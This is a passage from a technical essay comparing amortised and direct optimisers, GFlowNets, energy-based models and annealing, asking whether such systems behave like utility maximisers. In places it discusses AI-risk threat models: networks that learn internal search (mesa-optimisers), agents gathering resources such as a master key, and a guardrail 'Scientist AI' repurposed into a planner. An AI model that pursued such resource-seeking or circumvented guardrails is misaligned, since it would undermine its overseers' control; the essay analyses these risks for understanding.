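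Beren Millidge, who also compared active inference with control as inference, draws the distinction in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*. A direct optimiser works out its answer when a situation arises. In situation s, it returns

a(s) = the action a with the highest score u(s, a)

An amortised optimiser has a function f with adjustable weights φ. During training, an algorithm sets the weights so that f's outputs are as close as possible to a collection of good solutions. After that, the answer is just

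a(s) = f(s; φ)

The score u influenced the weights, but it doesn't appear in this formula. The network doesn't have to compare any actions. Chess programs that look ahead through possible moves are direct optimisers. Most other machine learning is amortised, including image classifiers and the policy networks of reinforcement learning.

### Why the two might behave differently

With enough computing power, a direct optimiser can find a plan unlike anything it has done before. An amortised one can only extend the patterns it learned, and Millidge doubts that neural networks can extend them very far. A chess program that searches needs only the rules and a lot of computing power, while one that chooses moves from learned patterns has to be trained on millions of games.

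Extra computing power brings a direct optimiser closer to the best action, whereas it brings an amortised optimiser closer to the distribution of solutions in its training data. Millidge gives the example of asking a language model to write a textbook from the year 2100 explaining how to align AI. The training data contain only people's guesses about what such a book would say, so a better model would imitate those guesses more faithfully.

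Millidge concludes that the safety of a direct optimiser with unlimited power depends entirely on its reward function, while the safety of an amortised one also depends on its training data. If dangerous behaviour is rare in the data, better training should also make it rare in the network, and the main danger is that the network generalises wrongly. He also expects fewer sudden jumps in ability from amortised agents, because networks improve smoothly with diminishing returns, and he thinks these agents are "likely much safer overall".

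This argument is weaker when developers use the extra computing power to produce more data. A commenter on the post pointed out that a reinforcement learning agent generates its own experience. With enough exploration, that experience will include whatever a direct optimiser would have found, and removing the dangerous parts could be as hard as restricting the search. This also applies to GFlowNets. In the tutorial that Leventov recommended, Bengio, Malkin and Jain (2022) explain that developers train a GFlowNet by querying its reward function on as many constructions as their computing power allows, so no fixed dataset limits it. The limit in the textbook example therefore applies much less to networks trained against a score than to networks that imitate existing text.

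### Networks that search, and searches that use networks

A network that answers from training may also be searching internally. For some problems, the only reliable way to predict the solution is to solve the problem, so training could produce a network that solves them. Writers on AI risk call such a network a mesa-optimiser. Millidge thinks this is possible but unlikely within a single pass through a network, which has a fixed number of layers and no obvious way to explore branching possibilities. Some commenters replied that nobody knows what architecture a search requires, and that language models are already good at imitating people who plan. Another answered that a network could appear to plan only because it has learned so many rules of thumb.

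Millidge also considered a search spread over many passes, in which each piece of text a model writes becomes input to the next pass. This is now ordinary practice. The reasoning models in *GFlowRL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) can write thousands of tokens before answering, which leaves room to try an approach, find that it fails and try another. The fixed number of layers limits such models much less.

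Many systems explicitly combine the two methods. In AlphaGo, one network suggests promising moves, another estimates how good a position is, and a search uses both to decide where to look. A delivery robot could have a network that proposes five routes out of thousands and a planner that compares the five. The robot can miss the best route if the network doesn't propose it, but it still maximises over the five. Millidge expects advanced AI to be a hybrid that relies mostly on amortisation. He thinks people are hybrids too, acting from habit on familiar tasks and planning when a task is new and important.

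Developers of language models can choose whether to do the extra computation during training or when the model answers. Best-of-n generates many replies to every question, but a model fine-tuned on the same reward needs to generate only one. Dai and Du describe fine-tuning as doing the work of inference during training instead of repeating it for every input.

### How a GFlowNet learns to sample

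A GFlowNet amortises sampling. Its designers compare the process to water flowing through a network of pipes. The water enters at the empty object, each pipe is a building step, and each finished object x is an outlet whose flow should equal its reward, R(x). At each junction, the GFlowNet picks a pipe with probability proportional to the flow through it.

Suppose a GFlowNet plans walks through a town. Each walk has two turns, and the four possible walks have rewards of 8, 4, 2 and 2, based on walkers' ratings. The total flow is 16, and 12 of it goes left at the first turn because the walks with rewards of 8 and 4 both start that way.

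| Walk | Reward | First turn | Second turn | Probability of the walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, left | 8 | 3/4 | 2/3 | 0.5 |
| Left, right | 4 | 3/4 | 1/3 | 0.25 |
| Right, left | 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0.125 |
| Right, right | 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0.125 |

To learn these probabilities, the network needs a condition that it can check one walk at a time. Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, supplied the one that became standard. For every sequence of steps from the empty object s₀ to a finished object x,

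Z · Π P_F(s_t | s_{t−1}) = R(x) · Π P_B(s_{t−1} | s_t)

where Π means that we multiply over all the steps. P_F, the forward policy, gives the probability of each building step. P_B, the backward policy, gives the probability that a partly built object came from a particular predecessor. Z is the network's own estimate of the total reward. Every partial walk has only one possible predecessor, so here P_B is always 1, and for the first walk the condition says that 16 × 3/4 × 2/3 = 8.

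During training, the network builds an object and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce

(log of the left side − log of the right side)²

If an untrained network had the correct Z but turned each way half the time, the left side would be 4 for every walk. The walk with reward 4 would have a loss of zero. The walk with reward 8 would have a loss of (log 4 − log 8)² = 0.48, which training would reduce by making that walk more likely. The two walks with reward 2 would each have the same loss, which training would reduce by making them less likely. Whitammer and colleagues proved that if the loss is zero for every sequence, the network samples objects exactly in proportion to their rewards. Training doesn't require listing all the objects and adding up their rewards.

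In one test, the researchers generated short proteins that might kill microbes. The reward was a classifier's estimate of the probability that a protein would work. Each method produced 2,048 proteins, and the researchers kept the 100 with the highest rewards. They measured diversity as the average number of edits needed to turn one protein into another.

| Method | Average reward of the top 100 | Diversity |
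|---|---|---|
| GFlowNet with trajectory balance | 0.85 | 18.4 |
| GFlowNet with earlier training methods | 0.78 | 12.6 |
| Soft actor-critic (reinforcement learning) | 0.80 | 8.4 |
| Markov chain Monte Carlo | 0.75 | 12.6 |

The GFlowNet did best on both measures, although it was not trained to maximise reward. But the researchers took the top 100 from a larger batch, so the whole procedure was closer to maximising than the network alone was. A laboratory using the method would presumably also select the top candidates, since it can test only a few.

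### Why designers raise the reward to a power

Designers can also build the preference for high rewards into the network by training it on R(x)^β instead of R(x). With β = 4, the four walks have rewards of 4,096, 256, 16 and 16, and the GFlowNet takes the best one about 93% of the time. With β = 8, this rises to 99.6%. If we write the reward as exp(−E(x)), raising it to the power β gives exp(−βE(x)), so β is 1 divided by the temperature.

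Tiapkin, Naumov and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL*, trained networks to design molecules that bind to a particular protein, with the reward raised to the power of 4, 8, 10 or 16. There were about 10¹⁶ possible molecules, so good ones can be as badly outnumbered as the robot's one excellent plan among a million mediocre ones. Suppose a million molecules have a reward of 4 for every one that has a reward of 8. A network trained on the plain reward would then produce the mediocre kind 500,000 times as often as the good kind. An exponent of 10 would reduce this to about 980 times, and an exponent of 16 to about 15 times.

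### The proof that GFlowNet training is reinforcement learning

Tiapkin and colleagues showed how to train a GFlowNet as an entropy-regularised reinforcement learning agent. The agent receives a reward of log P_B(s | s′) for each building step from s to s′, and log R(x) for finishing with x. Here P_B is the GFlowNet's backward policy and R is its reward function. Using the soft Bellman equations, they proved that the best policy for these rewards at a temperature of 1 is exactly the GFlowNet's forward policy.

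For a finished object, the soft value is V(x) = log R(x) = log F(x). Now work backwards. If V(s′) = log F(s′) for every object that can follow s, then

Q(s, s′) = log P_B(s | s′) + log F(s′) = log F(s → s′)

V(s) = log Σ F(s → s′) = log F(s)

The soft agent takes each step with probability exp(Q(s, s′) − V(s)), which equals F(s → s′)/F(s), the GFlowNet's probability for the same step. In the walking example, the value of turning left is log 12 and the value at the start is log 16, so the agent turns left with probability 12/16, or 3/4.

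Researchers had thought that this worked only for trees, in which there is one way to build each object. Suppose a molecule consists of two fragments, each of type A or B, and their order doesn't matter. The agent can build AB in two ways, by adding A first or B first. If it gets a reward only at the end, it treats these as separate options and makes AB twice as often as it should, relative to AA and BB. The rewards for the building steps correct this.

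| Molecule | Reward | Probability without the correction | Probability with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 8 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| AB | 4 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| BB | 4 | 0.2 | 0.25 |

The theorem requires a fixed backward policy, an entropy weight of exactly 1, and no discounting of later rewards. In *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments*, Deleu, Nouri and colleagues (2024) extended it to any temperature and to rewards that arrive during construction. They also proved that the trajectory balance loss is a constant multiple of the loss in path consistency learning, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 2017. When they used both losses to build evolutionary trees, the correlations between reward and log-probability differed by at most 0.04 on each of six biological datasets.

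Both proofs assume that each step has only one possible result, which is true when a network assembles a molecule or writes down a plan, but not when a robot drives through traffic. Deleu and colleagues say there is no agreed way to guarantee that the right policy exists if chance affects the steps and an object can arise in several ways. Bengio and colleagues regard this assumption as natural because they see the steps as internal choices, such as what to attend to or which memory to retrieve.

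In the original GFlowNet paper of 2021, PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, did badly at this kind of sampling. Zykova-Myzina, Gritsaev and colleagues (2026) explain in *Proximal Policy Optimization for Amortized Discrete Sampling* that the experiment left out both the entropy term and the rewards for building steps, so the best policy would always produce the single object with the highest reward. Their version of PPO, which includes both, learned faster than the usual GFlowNet methods on a range of tasks.

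Leventov's contrast with "pure" reinforcement learning still holds, because a GFlowNet does differ from an agent without an entropy term. But these results show that one of his four examples is a familiar kind of reinforcement learning agent, and that deleting two terms from its objective would make it a maximiser.

### Language models that match a distribution of rewards

*FlowRL* (2025) applied GFlowNet training to language models that solve problems in mathematics and programming. It aimed to counter the tendency of ordinary reward training to concentrate on one way of solving a problem and neglect other valid ones. On mathematics tests, it reported an average improvement of 10.0% over GRPO, a common reward-maximising method, and 5.1% over PPO.

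FlowRL uses a small extra network to estimate Z for each problem. Liu and colleagues found that this network made training unstable and contributed almost nothing to accuracy, which averaged 35.6% with the network and 36.2% when they replaced its output with random numbers. They instead estimated log Z from the batch of answers the model had already generated for each problem, and could then train models with as many as 235 billion parameters. A 14-billion-parameter model trained this way reached a rating of 2048 on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, 144 points above the FlowRL model of the same size.

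Both methods multiply the reward by a number β, and their target is the ideal distribution for reward training with a KL penalty of strength 1/β. The developers of an assistant that answers questions about parcels would therefore be aiming for the same model whether they described their goal as maximising a penalised reward or matching a distribution. The two approaches may train differently, and Liu and colleagues don't claim that training always reaches the target.

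When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, matching the distribution hardly conflicts with maximising. Suppose the original model solves a problem by algebra 16% of the time and with a diagram 4% of the time, and is otherwise wrong. With β = 5, the target is 78% algebra, 19% diagram and 3% wrong. As β increases, the share of wrong answers approaches zero, but algebra remains four times as common as the diagram. Any mixture of correct answers, including algebra every time, would maximise the reward. The GFlowNet objective therefore mostly determines how often each correct method is used, which the reward doesn't specify.

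*SkillFlow* (2026) uses GFlowNet training in a system that coordinates AI agents. In its version of the equivalence, a reward exponent of β corresponds to an entropy temperature of 1/β. The objects here are sequences of actions, so a GFlowNet can be part of an agent.

### Amortisation and sampling are separate choices

A designer can choose whether a system searches for an answer or answers directly from what it learned in training, and can separately choose whether it takes the best option or samples from the options. There are systems with each of the four combinations.

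| | Searches each time | Answers from training |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the best option | Search planner | Trained greedy policy |
| Samples in proportion to reward | Markov chain Monte Carlo | GFlowNet |

Markov chain Monte Carlo starts with any object and repeatedly proposes a small random change. In its simplest form, it accepts every change that raises the reward, and accepts a change that lowers the reward with a probability equal to the new reward divided by the old one. If it runs for long enough, it visits each object in proportion to its reward.

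Suppose a flood closes the best of the four walks and reduces its reward to 0. Given the new rewards, a search planner always takes the walk with reward 4, and Markov chain Monte Carlo takes the three open walks with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Unless their training covered floods, the greedy policy still heads for the flooded walk every time and the GFlowNet does so half the time. The two systems that search adapt at once, although one maximises and the other samples.

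A GFlowNet has an advantage over Markov chain Monte Carlo when good objects are far apart. Whitammer and colleagues used a test grid with regions of reward 0.501 separated by wide troughs of reward 0.001. A chain accepts a proposed step into a trough only about once in 500 attempts, so it can stay in one region for a very long time. A GFlowNet builds each object from scratch, so it doesn't have to cross a trough between samples. Bengio, in *Generative Flow Networks*, writes that he used to think this problem intractable. Amortisation moves part of the difficulty into training, because the network has to find the distant regions before it can learn to sample from them.

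Amortisation alone does little to distinguish a system from a utility maximiser in situations its training covered well. A greedy policy that perfectly copies a search planner makes the same choices there, so those choices fit the same utility function. If the planner usually took the master key, the policy will take it too, without predicting what the key would let it do.

A planner and an amortised policy can behave differently in a new situation. If someone fits locks to a warehouse that never had any, a planner with a good enough model of the world can work out that a key would help, while a policy that has never needed a key may just push at the door. This limits how an amortised agent comes to gather resources, and developers can learn something about the limit by examining the training data. But the limit disappears if the network has learned to search, or if someone adds a planner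 that uses the network.

### Scientist AI

Bengio's most ambitious use for such samplers is an AI that is not an agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that combines a world model, which generates theories to explain observations, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. According to *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), the long-term plan is to train both from scratch to approximate Bayesian beliefs, possibly with GFlowNet methods that sample and weigh the theories.

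The reward for a theory would be its prior probability multiplied by the probability it gives to the data. As Bengio and colleagues explain, a GFlowNet with this reward samples from the Bayesian posterior. For the person who woke to a wet street, the rewards are 0.27 for rain and 0.14 for a dry night with street cleaning, so the network would answer "rain" 66% of the time, which is the correct probability. The exponent on the reward has to be 1 here. Raising the rewards to the fourth power, as a designer of molecules might, would make the network answer "rain" 93% of the time, which is badly overconfident.

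The main reason to expect such a system to be safer is that its reward depends on how plausible a theory was beforehand and how well it fits the observations, not on what happens after the AI reports it. The warehouse robot, by contrast, scores the futures its actions would bring about. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* adds that the AI would have no freedom in choosing its output, because it must give the best estimate of a probability. If that estimate were 66%, an ideal Scientist AI would say 66% even if someone would act on the answer in a way that affected the AI.

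A real network would only approximate this, and it could be wrong about unfamiliar questions. Amortisation also doesn't rule out that training has produced an internal search for something else, in which case the network's errors might not be random.

The AI's designers also can't control all the ways its answers are used. One intended use is as a guardrail, where the AI might estimate the probability that another AI's proposed action would cause harm, so that operators could block the action if the probability was too high. But someone could also ask the AI for the probability that each of a thousand plans would keep the pesticide away from the food, and have a robot carry out the plan with the highest probability. The combined system would be a search planner, even though the network and its reward hadn't changed.

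## Normalisation: what dividing by the total changes

Normalisation turned the wet street's scores, 0.27 for rain and 0.14 for a dry night, into probabilities by dividing each score by their total. Someone who only wants to know which explanation is more likely can skip this step, because 0.27 is already larger than 0.14.

In an energy-based model the total is the partition function, Z. For any two options x and y,

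p(x) / p(y) = exp(E(y) − E(x))

Z is the same for every option, so it cancels when two options are compared, and a system can pick the option with the lowest energy without computing it. Markov chain Monte Carlo doesn't require computing Z either, because it compares two options at a time, but Z must be finite. Minimising the energy can work even when Z is infinite. *Loss Functions for Energy-Based Models* (LeCun and Huang, 2004) gives the example of a model that computes y = x² with an energy that levels off far from the right answer. Suppose the energy is (y − x²)² up to a maximum of 1. The lowest point is still at y = x², but exp(−E) never falls below exp(−1), or about 0.37, however far away y is. Adding that up over all possible values of y gives infinity, so the model still has a best answer, but its energies can't be turned into probabilities.

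### Probabilities have to share a fixed total

When energies define probabilities, changing one option's energy changes the probability of every option. The delivery robot's four routes had energies of −10, −9, −5 and 0, and at T = 1 the first route had a probability of 0.727. Lowering the third route's energy from −5 to −9 reduces the first route's probability to 0.576, although the first route's energy is still −10. A robot that minimises energy takes the first route in both cases.

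The same dependence shapes how a model learns from data. Maximum likelihood, the standard method, adjusts the network's weights θ to make the data as probable as possible. Since −log p(x) = E(x) + log Z, this means minimising

L(θ) = (average of E over the data) + log Z

Lowering every energy by 1 reduces the first term by 1 and raises log Z by 1, so it achieves nothing. To see what does help, we need the slope of log Z:

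d(log Z)/dθ = (1/Z) Σ exp(−E(x)) · (−dE(x)/dθ) = −Σ p(x) dE(x)/dθ

The slope of the loss is therefore

dL/dθ = (average of dE/dθ over the data) − (average of dE/dθ over the model's own distribution)

Training moves the weights against this slope, so it lowers the energy of the data and raises the energy of whatever the model would produce. These two effects balance when the model produces each output as often as it occurs in the data.

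Suppose each of the four types of crime in the city's reports has its own adjustable energy, starting at 0. One training step with a step size of 1 changes each energy by the model's probability for that type minus its share of the reports.

| Crime | Share of reports | Model at the start | Change in energy | Model after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle theft | 0.60 | 0.25 | −0.35 | 0.345 |
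| Burglary | 0.30 | 0.25 | −0.05 | 0.256 |
| Assault | 0.09 | 0.25 | +0.16 | 0.207 |
| Arson | 0.01 | 0.25 | +0.24 | 0.191 |

The four changes add up to zero. Arson's energy rises because the model produces arson more often than it occurs in the reports.

Now suppose the council asks residents to rate the harm of each crime from 0 to 10, and trains a network by regression, which reduces (prediction − rating)². The error for arson depends only on the prediction and the rating for arson. If residents give all four crimes an 8, the network can do so too. Someone who writes a utility by hand has the same freedom, and can give every route a 10. Probabilities compete because each report has only one type of crime, but any number of outcomes can be good or bad. (In a neural network, the crimes share weights, so training on one usually shifts the others as well, but the regression loss doesn't require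 this.)

This difference doesn't separate energies from rewards. Developers often train a language model's reward function on people's judgements of which of two replies is better. The usual loss raises the score of the preferred reply and lowers the score of the other. It is also the maximum-likelihood loss for an energy-based model with only two options, so a reward can be learned in the same kind of way as an energy.

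### Learning without computing the total

Maximum likelihood needs fresh samples from the model at every training step, which can take a lot of computing. Dai and Du show that most alternatives still lower the energy of the data but replace the model's samples with ones that take less computing to produce. Contrastive divergence, for example, starts from real data and changes it by a few random steps. This saves time, but those steps never reach a region far from the data where the energy is wrongly low, so training doesn't correct the error.

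Noise-contrastive estimation avoids sampling from the model altogether by setting a classifier the task of telling real data from fakes. Suppose we mix the crime reports with an equal number of invented ones, in which each type of crime has a probability of 0.25. For a report of type x, the ideal classifier's probability that it is real is

p(x) / (p(x) + 0.25)

The ideal classifier gives a probability of 0.71 that a bicycle theft came from the real data rather than the noise, and 0.04 for an arson. We build the classifier from the energy by writing p(x) as exp(−E(x) − c), where c is one extra number for the network to learn. If training succeeds completely, c equals log Z, and we never have to compute the sum Z. If bicycle theft's energy is set to 0, for example, c would be 0.51.

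In another version, the network has to find one real report among several invented ones. Z cancels because it appears in every candidate's score, so c is unnecessary, but the network never learns Z. Both versions need realistic fakes, because a classifier could spot random strings of letters without learning anything about crime.

### LeCun's case for leaving energies unnormalised

LeCun prefers not to normalise when the aim is a decision. In their slides, he and Huang write that "we should never, ever, EVER have to normalize" over inputs such as images. He argues that Z is hard to compute, and that a decision only requires the right answer to have the lowest energy, so learning the correct probability of every wrong answer solves a harder problem than necessary. Z is easy to compute for a classifier with three labels, though, so his case is much stronger for images and sentences than for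 short lists of labels.

LeCun also wants designers to have more freedom. Speech recognisers, for example, multiply the probability of a sequence of sounds by the probability of the recording given those sounds. Engineers found that the system worked better if they raised the first probability to some power, but this breaks the normalisation, and they then had to justify it. If the two factors are treated as energies, the power is just a weight on one of them. LeCun and colleagues conclude that probabilistic modelling has serious drawbacks and that designers should avoid it when the application doesn't need it.

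Some applications do need normalisation. Besides picking the best answer, one may want to rank all the answers, detect whether a single answer is acceptable, or report probabilities to a person or another program. For reporting probabilities, "differences of energies must be just so" (LeCun, 2006).

Dropping Z also removes the term that stopped training from lowering every energy at once. If the loss is simply the energy of the correct answer, a flexible network can give every answer the same low energy, and LeCun and Huang demonstrate this collapse. One remedy is a margin loss, which compares the correct answer with the wrong answer that has the lowest energy:

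loss = max(0, m + E(correct) − E(wrong))

The classifier's energies for its photograph of a cat were −3 for "cat", −1 for "dog" and 0 for "fox". If the margin m is 1, the loss is max(0, 1 − 3 + 1) = 0, so training doesn't change these energies. Maximum likelihood would keep lowering the energy of "cat" relative to the others, because its loss is still −log 0.84 = 0.17. A margin loss pushes some energies down and others up only until the gap between them reaches m, so the final energies don't measure how often each label occurs.

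An unnormalised energy that a system uses only to find its minimum is formally a cost function, because it assigns a number to each option and the system looks for the option with the lowest number. The probabilistic reading was the best reason to think a learned energy might not be a cost function, and LeCun's approach does without that reading.

### Adding two energies

The difference shows up when someone combines two models. Suppose a parcel is missing, and one model uses the courier's location record to estimate where it is, while another uses footage from a doorbell camera. Multiplying their probabilities is the same as adding their energies.

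| Place | First model | Second model | Sum of energies | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Porch | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.30 | 0.278 |
| Shed | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.43 | 0.667 |
| Neighbour | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.91 | 0.056 |

Nobody had to choose weights, because both energies are negative logarithms of probabilities and so have the same unit. But Dai and Du show from Bayes' rule that the product is correct only if the two kinds of evidence are independent once we know where the parcel is, and the sum includes the prior only once. If couriers leave 60% of parcels on the porch, 30% in the shed and 10% with a neighbour, and both models already include these figures, we have to divide the product by them. After rescaling, the probabilities become 0.143, 0.686 and 0.171, so the neighbour is now more likely than the porch. These corrections depend on facts about couriers and cameras that someone could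 check.

Suppose the courier has to decide where to leave the next parcel. Two networks have been trained with margin losses, one to score the effort of the walk and the other to score the risk of theft.

| Place | Walk | Theft | Walk + theft | Walk + theft/10 | Walk + theft/100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Porch | 0 | 30 | 30 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Shed | 1 | 10 | 11 | 2 | 1.1 |
| Neighbour | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

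The courier should go to the neighbour, the shed or the porch, depending on the weight given to the theft scores. Dividing those scores by 10 or 100 doesn't change which place the theft network prefers, so its training provides no basis for choosing among the three columns. Someone has to decide how much walking a prevented theft is worth. Adding two utilities raises the same problem, because the unit of each is arbitrary. Dai and Du say that when energies come from regression or margin training, their sum is "better read as an objective" than as a product of distributions.

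Normalising afterwards doesn't solve this. Putting the theft scores into the Boltzmann formula gives the neighbour a probability above 99.99% at T = 1 and about 71% at T = 10, and the margin training doesn't determine which temperature is right. More generally, LeCun and colleagues point out that whether such numbers are good probabilities depends on how the energy was learned. LeCun and Huang admit that unnormalised energies have no simple way of combining, but accept this because they would train the whole system together. That requires the designers to know all the parts in advance, so it doesn't work when a customer adds a new requirement to a finished product.

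Averaging two models is harder than multiplying them because it requires both values of Z. If we think one of the two parcel models is right but don't know which, we should average their probabilities. If we add their values of exp(−E) instead, the model with the larger total gets more influence, and adding a constant to its energies would change how much influence it gets.

### Kona: constraints instead of probabilities

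Logical Intelligence announced an energy-based reasoning model called Kona 1.0 in January 2026 and named LeCun as the founding chair of its technical research board. In the announcement, LeCun describes reasoning as an optimisation problem in which a system minimises an energy function. The product page, *Kona 1.0*, has the slogan "Certainty, Not Probability" and says that Kona enforces constraints rather than predicting likely outcomes.

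The fullest description of Kona is in *Energy-Based Models for Reasoning, LLMs for the Interface* (2026), a post on the company's site. Kona learns to assign a single number, the energy, to a reasoning trace such as a partial plan or proof. Lower energy means that the trace is more consistent with "constraints / objectives". The traces are lists of continuous numbers instead of words, so Kona can use the slope of the energy to revise any part of one. The post doesn't state the training loss or whether the energy is normalised at any stage, and the company does not appear to have published a technical paper on Kona.

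On this description, Kona's energy is a cost function over candidate solutions. It isn't measured in joules, it doesn't score beliefs, and the company rejects the probabilistic reading. If the slogan is accurate, Kona is a poor example of an AI that minimises an energy instead of a cost, because probability is what could have made the two differ.

Without knowing the training loss, however, nobody outside the company can check that Kona doesn't look for likely outcomes. If its designers trained it by maximum likelihood, the trace with the lowest energy would be the most probable one. The company's main public test, Sudoku, can't show whether this is the case. Every correctly completed grid obeys the rules, so a model of which grids are common and a model of which grids are allowed would give their lowest energies to the same grids. In a factory, the two kinds of model could differ. If workers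 usually skip a safety check, a model of the factory's records would give a low energy to skipping it.

The Sudoku results are the company's own. According to *What Sudoku Reveals About AI Reasoning Architectures* (2026), Kona solved 96.2% of hard puzzles in a public demonstration, in 313 milliseconds on average, while leading language models together solved 2%. The company had stopped the language models from running code and had not trained them on Sudoku. Kona had learned the constraints of Sudoku, though the company says it did so without seeing solved puzzles. The post attributes the language models' failures to an "inherent structural limitation" of producing an answer one token at a time.

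That explanation looks wrong. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) reports that an ordinary network of this type, trained on 2.7 million Sudoku puzzles, fully solved 97.5% of 150,000 new ones. These puzzles differed from Kona's and may have been easier, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable, but the result shows that a model can solve Sudoku while generating tokens in order. Sudoku is also a weak test of energy-based models. In *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000x Faster than Looped Models*, Whittington (2026) trained a version of an energy function from the 1980s for 42 milliseconds, and it then solved 99.996% of a set of very hard puzzles. Whittington warns against using such easily solved puzzles to judge whether a reasoning method will scale.

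The general mechanism the company describes is credible, because other researchers have published a similar method, along with their code. In *Energy-Based Reasoners*, Chen, Gladstone and colleagues (2026) trained a small network whose energy measures how well an internal state fits the starting grid. The system follows the slope downhill until it is nearly flat and keeps the candidate with the lowest energy. It solved 99.9% of the same very hard puzzles. This supports the idea behind Kona but isn't evidence about Kona itself.

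The company's results in formal mathematics aren't direct evidence about Kona either. Logical Intelligence (2026) reports that Aleph, its coding agent, solved 668 of the 672 problems on PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems. Aleph coordinates calls to Kona, language models and other tools, and a separate program checks every proof. The certainty that the proofs are correct comes from this checker, which would reject a bad proof whatever energy a model had given it.

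"Certainty" can also mean repeatability. TWiT's *Why Energy-Based AI Models Could Change How Businesses Use Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an AI-written and human-reviewed summary of an interview with the company's Patrick Hillmann, says that energy-based models always choose the lowest energy and so give "deterministic and repeatable results". A language model that always picks the most probable token is repeatable in the same sense. A system with a mistaken energy function would make the same mistake every time.

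How an energy combines its parts determines whether a low value guarantees that a plan breaks no rules. *Not Too Hard, Not Too Easy* (2026) defines an energy for training a Sudoku solver as a weighted sum. Two terms compare the grid with the known solution, and the third penalises repeated digits. A row with two 5s and no 3 adds 2 to that penalty before averaging. The researchers have to set the weights. If Kona's single number likewise adds constraints to objectives, a large enough gain on an objective could outweigh a broken constraint, as it did when the delivery robot drove through the playground. To rule this out, the company would have to treat some constraints as absolute limits, and it hasn't said in its posts whether it does.

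According to its product page, Kona decides which actions other software may take. LeCun and colleagues call this kind of problem detection, because the system has to compare the energy of one proposed action with a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 4, and the safe and dangerous actions have energies of 1 and 6 in one situation and 5 and 10 in another. A margin loss could be zero in both, since the safe action is 5 units lower each time, but the threshold would block both actions in the second situation. If the energies there were −3 and 2, it would allow both. Kona therefore needs energies that are comparable across situations, and training it only to give the best option the lowest energy would not ensure that.

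## Local descent on an energy and the ideal of global optimisation

Most systems that minimise an energy move downhill from a starting state until no nearby state has lower energy. Someone could argue that this sets them apart from the textbook utility maximiser, which compares all its options and takes the best, however different that is from what it was about to do. A system that only moves downhill can reach only the states that a downhill path connects to its starting point, so it may never reach the extreme plans that make people worry about maximisers.

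A small example shows what the argument gets right. Let the configuration be a single number, y, with the energy

E(y) = (y² − 1)² + 0.3y

The first term is zero at y = 1 and y = −1, and the second slightly lowers the energy when y is negative. The graph has two valleys with a ridge between them.

| Place | y | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Floor of the left valley | −1.04 | −0.31 |
| Top of the ridge | 0.08 | 1.01 |
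| Floor of the right valley | 0.96 | 0.29 |

The floor of the left valley is the global minimum, the lowest point anywhere. The floor of the right valley is only a local minimum, lower than all the points near it. Gradient descent looks for a minimum by repeatedly taking a step against the slope:

y ← y − η(4y³ − 4y + 0.3)

where η sets the size of the step. With η = 0.1, a search that starts at 0.5 moves to 0.62, 0.74 and 0.85, and settles at 0.96. More steps won't help, because the slope there is zero. A search that starts at 0.1 ends in the same place, while one that starts at 0 ends at −1.04. A maximiser of −E that checked every value of y would choose −1.04 wherever it started.

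### Memories as local minima

Some systems are designed to stop at a nearby minimum. The networks that the physicist John Hopfield described in 1982 store each memory as a local minimum, like the network that recalled the warehouse inspection.

Suppose a Hopfield network has 16 units, one for each pixel of a four-by-four picture, with black as +1 and white as −1. Connections within the top half and within the bottom half have a strength of 3, and connections between the halves have a strength of 1. The network then has exactly four local minima:

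| Picture | Energy |
|---|---|
| All black | −232 |
| All white | −232 |
| Black above white | −104 |
| White above black | −104 |

If someone shows the network the black-above-white picture with two of the white pixels turned black, the energy starts at −64. As the network settles, only those two pixels change, which restores the picture, and the network stops at an energy of −104.

A search for the global minimum would have returned an all-black or all-white picture, whatever picture it was given. It would be useless as a memory, because the answer is supposed to depend on the starting point.

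The same kind of network can also solve problems in which stopping at a local minimum is a failure. In the 1980s, Hopfield and David Tank used one to look for short routes through a set of cities, where the nearest minimum usually gives a longer route than necessary. We can't tell from the energy function alone which use its designer had in mind.

### From local search towards global search

Restarting is the simplest way to improve a local search. If we pick starting points at random between −2 and 2 and take small steps, about 52% of searches reach the better valley. If we run ten searches, the chance that they all miss it is less than one in a thousand. We can then keep the result with the lowest energy.

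Restarts work less well when the configuration has many parts. Suppose it consists of 50 numbers, each with its own copy of this energy. To reach the global minimum, all 50 have to start to the left of the ridge, which happens about once in 180 trillion random starts. One could solve this problem by treating each number separately, but in most hard problems the best value for one part depends on the others.

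Another remedy is to add noise, so that the search sometimes climbs:

y ← y − ηE′(y) + √(2ηT) ξ

Here E′ is the slope, T is the temperature and ξ is a fresh random number from a bell-shaped distribution. With small steps, the search eventually visits each region about as often as the Boltzmann distribution predicts. At T = 0.1 it spends several hundred times as long in the left valley as in the right. Lowering T increases this ratio but makes the better valley harder to reach, because the time to cross a ridge of height h grows roughly in proportion to exp(h/T). The climb out of the right valley is 0.72, so this factor is about 1,300 at T = 0.1 and 1.7 million at T = 0.05.

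Simulated annealing starts hot and cools slowly. Scott Kirkpatrick, Daniel Gelatt and Mario Vecchi introduced it in 1983, and named it after the way metalworkers cool metal to remove defects. Stuart and Donald Geman proved a year later that slow enough cooling leads to the global minimum, and in 1988 Bruce Hajek worked out exactly how slow it has to be. Let d be the depth of the deepest trap, meaning the climb needed to leave the worst local minimum for somewhere lower. If the configurations are finite in number and the temperature at step k is

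T(k) = c / log(k + 1)

then the probability of being at a global minimum approaches 1 if c is at least d, and doesn't if c is smaller.

The schedule is hopelessly slow in practice. For a trap of depth 10, it requires these numbers of steps:

| Temperature | Steps needed to reach it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 22,000 |
| 0.5 | 490 million |
| 0.1 | 2.7 × 10⁴³ |

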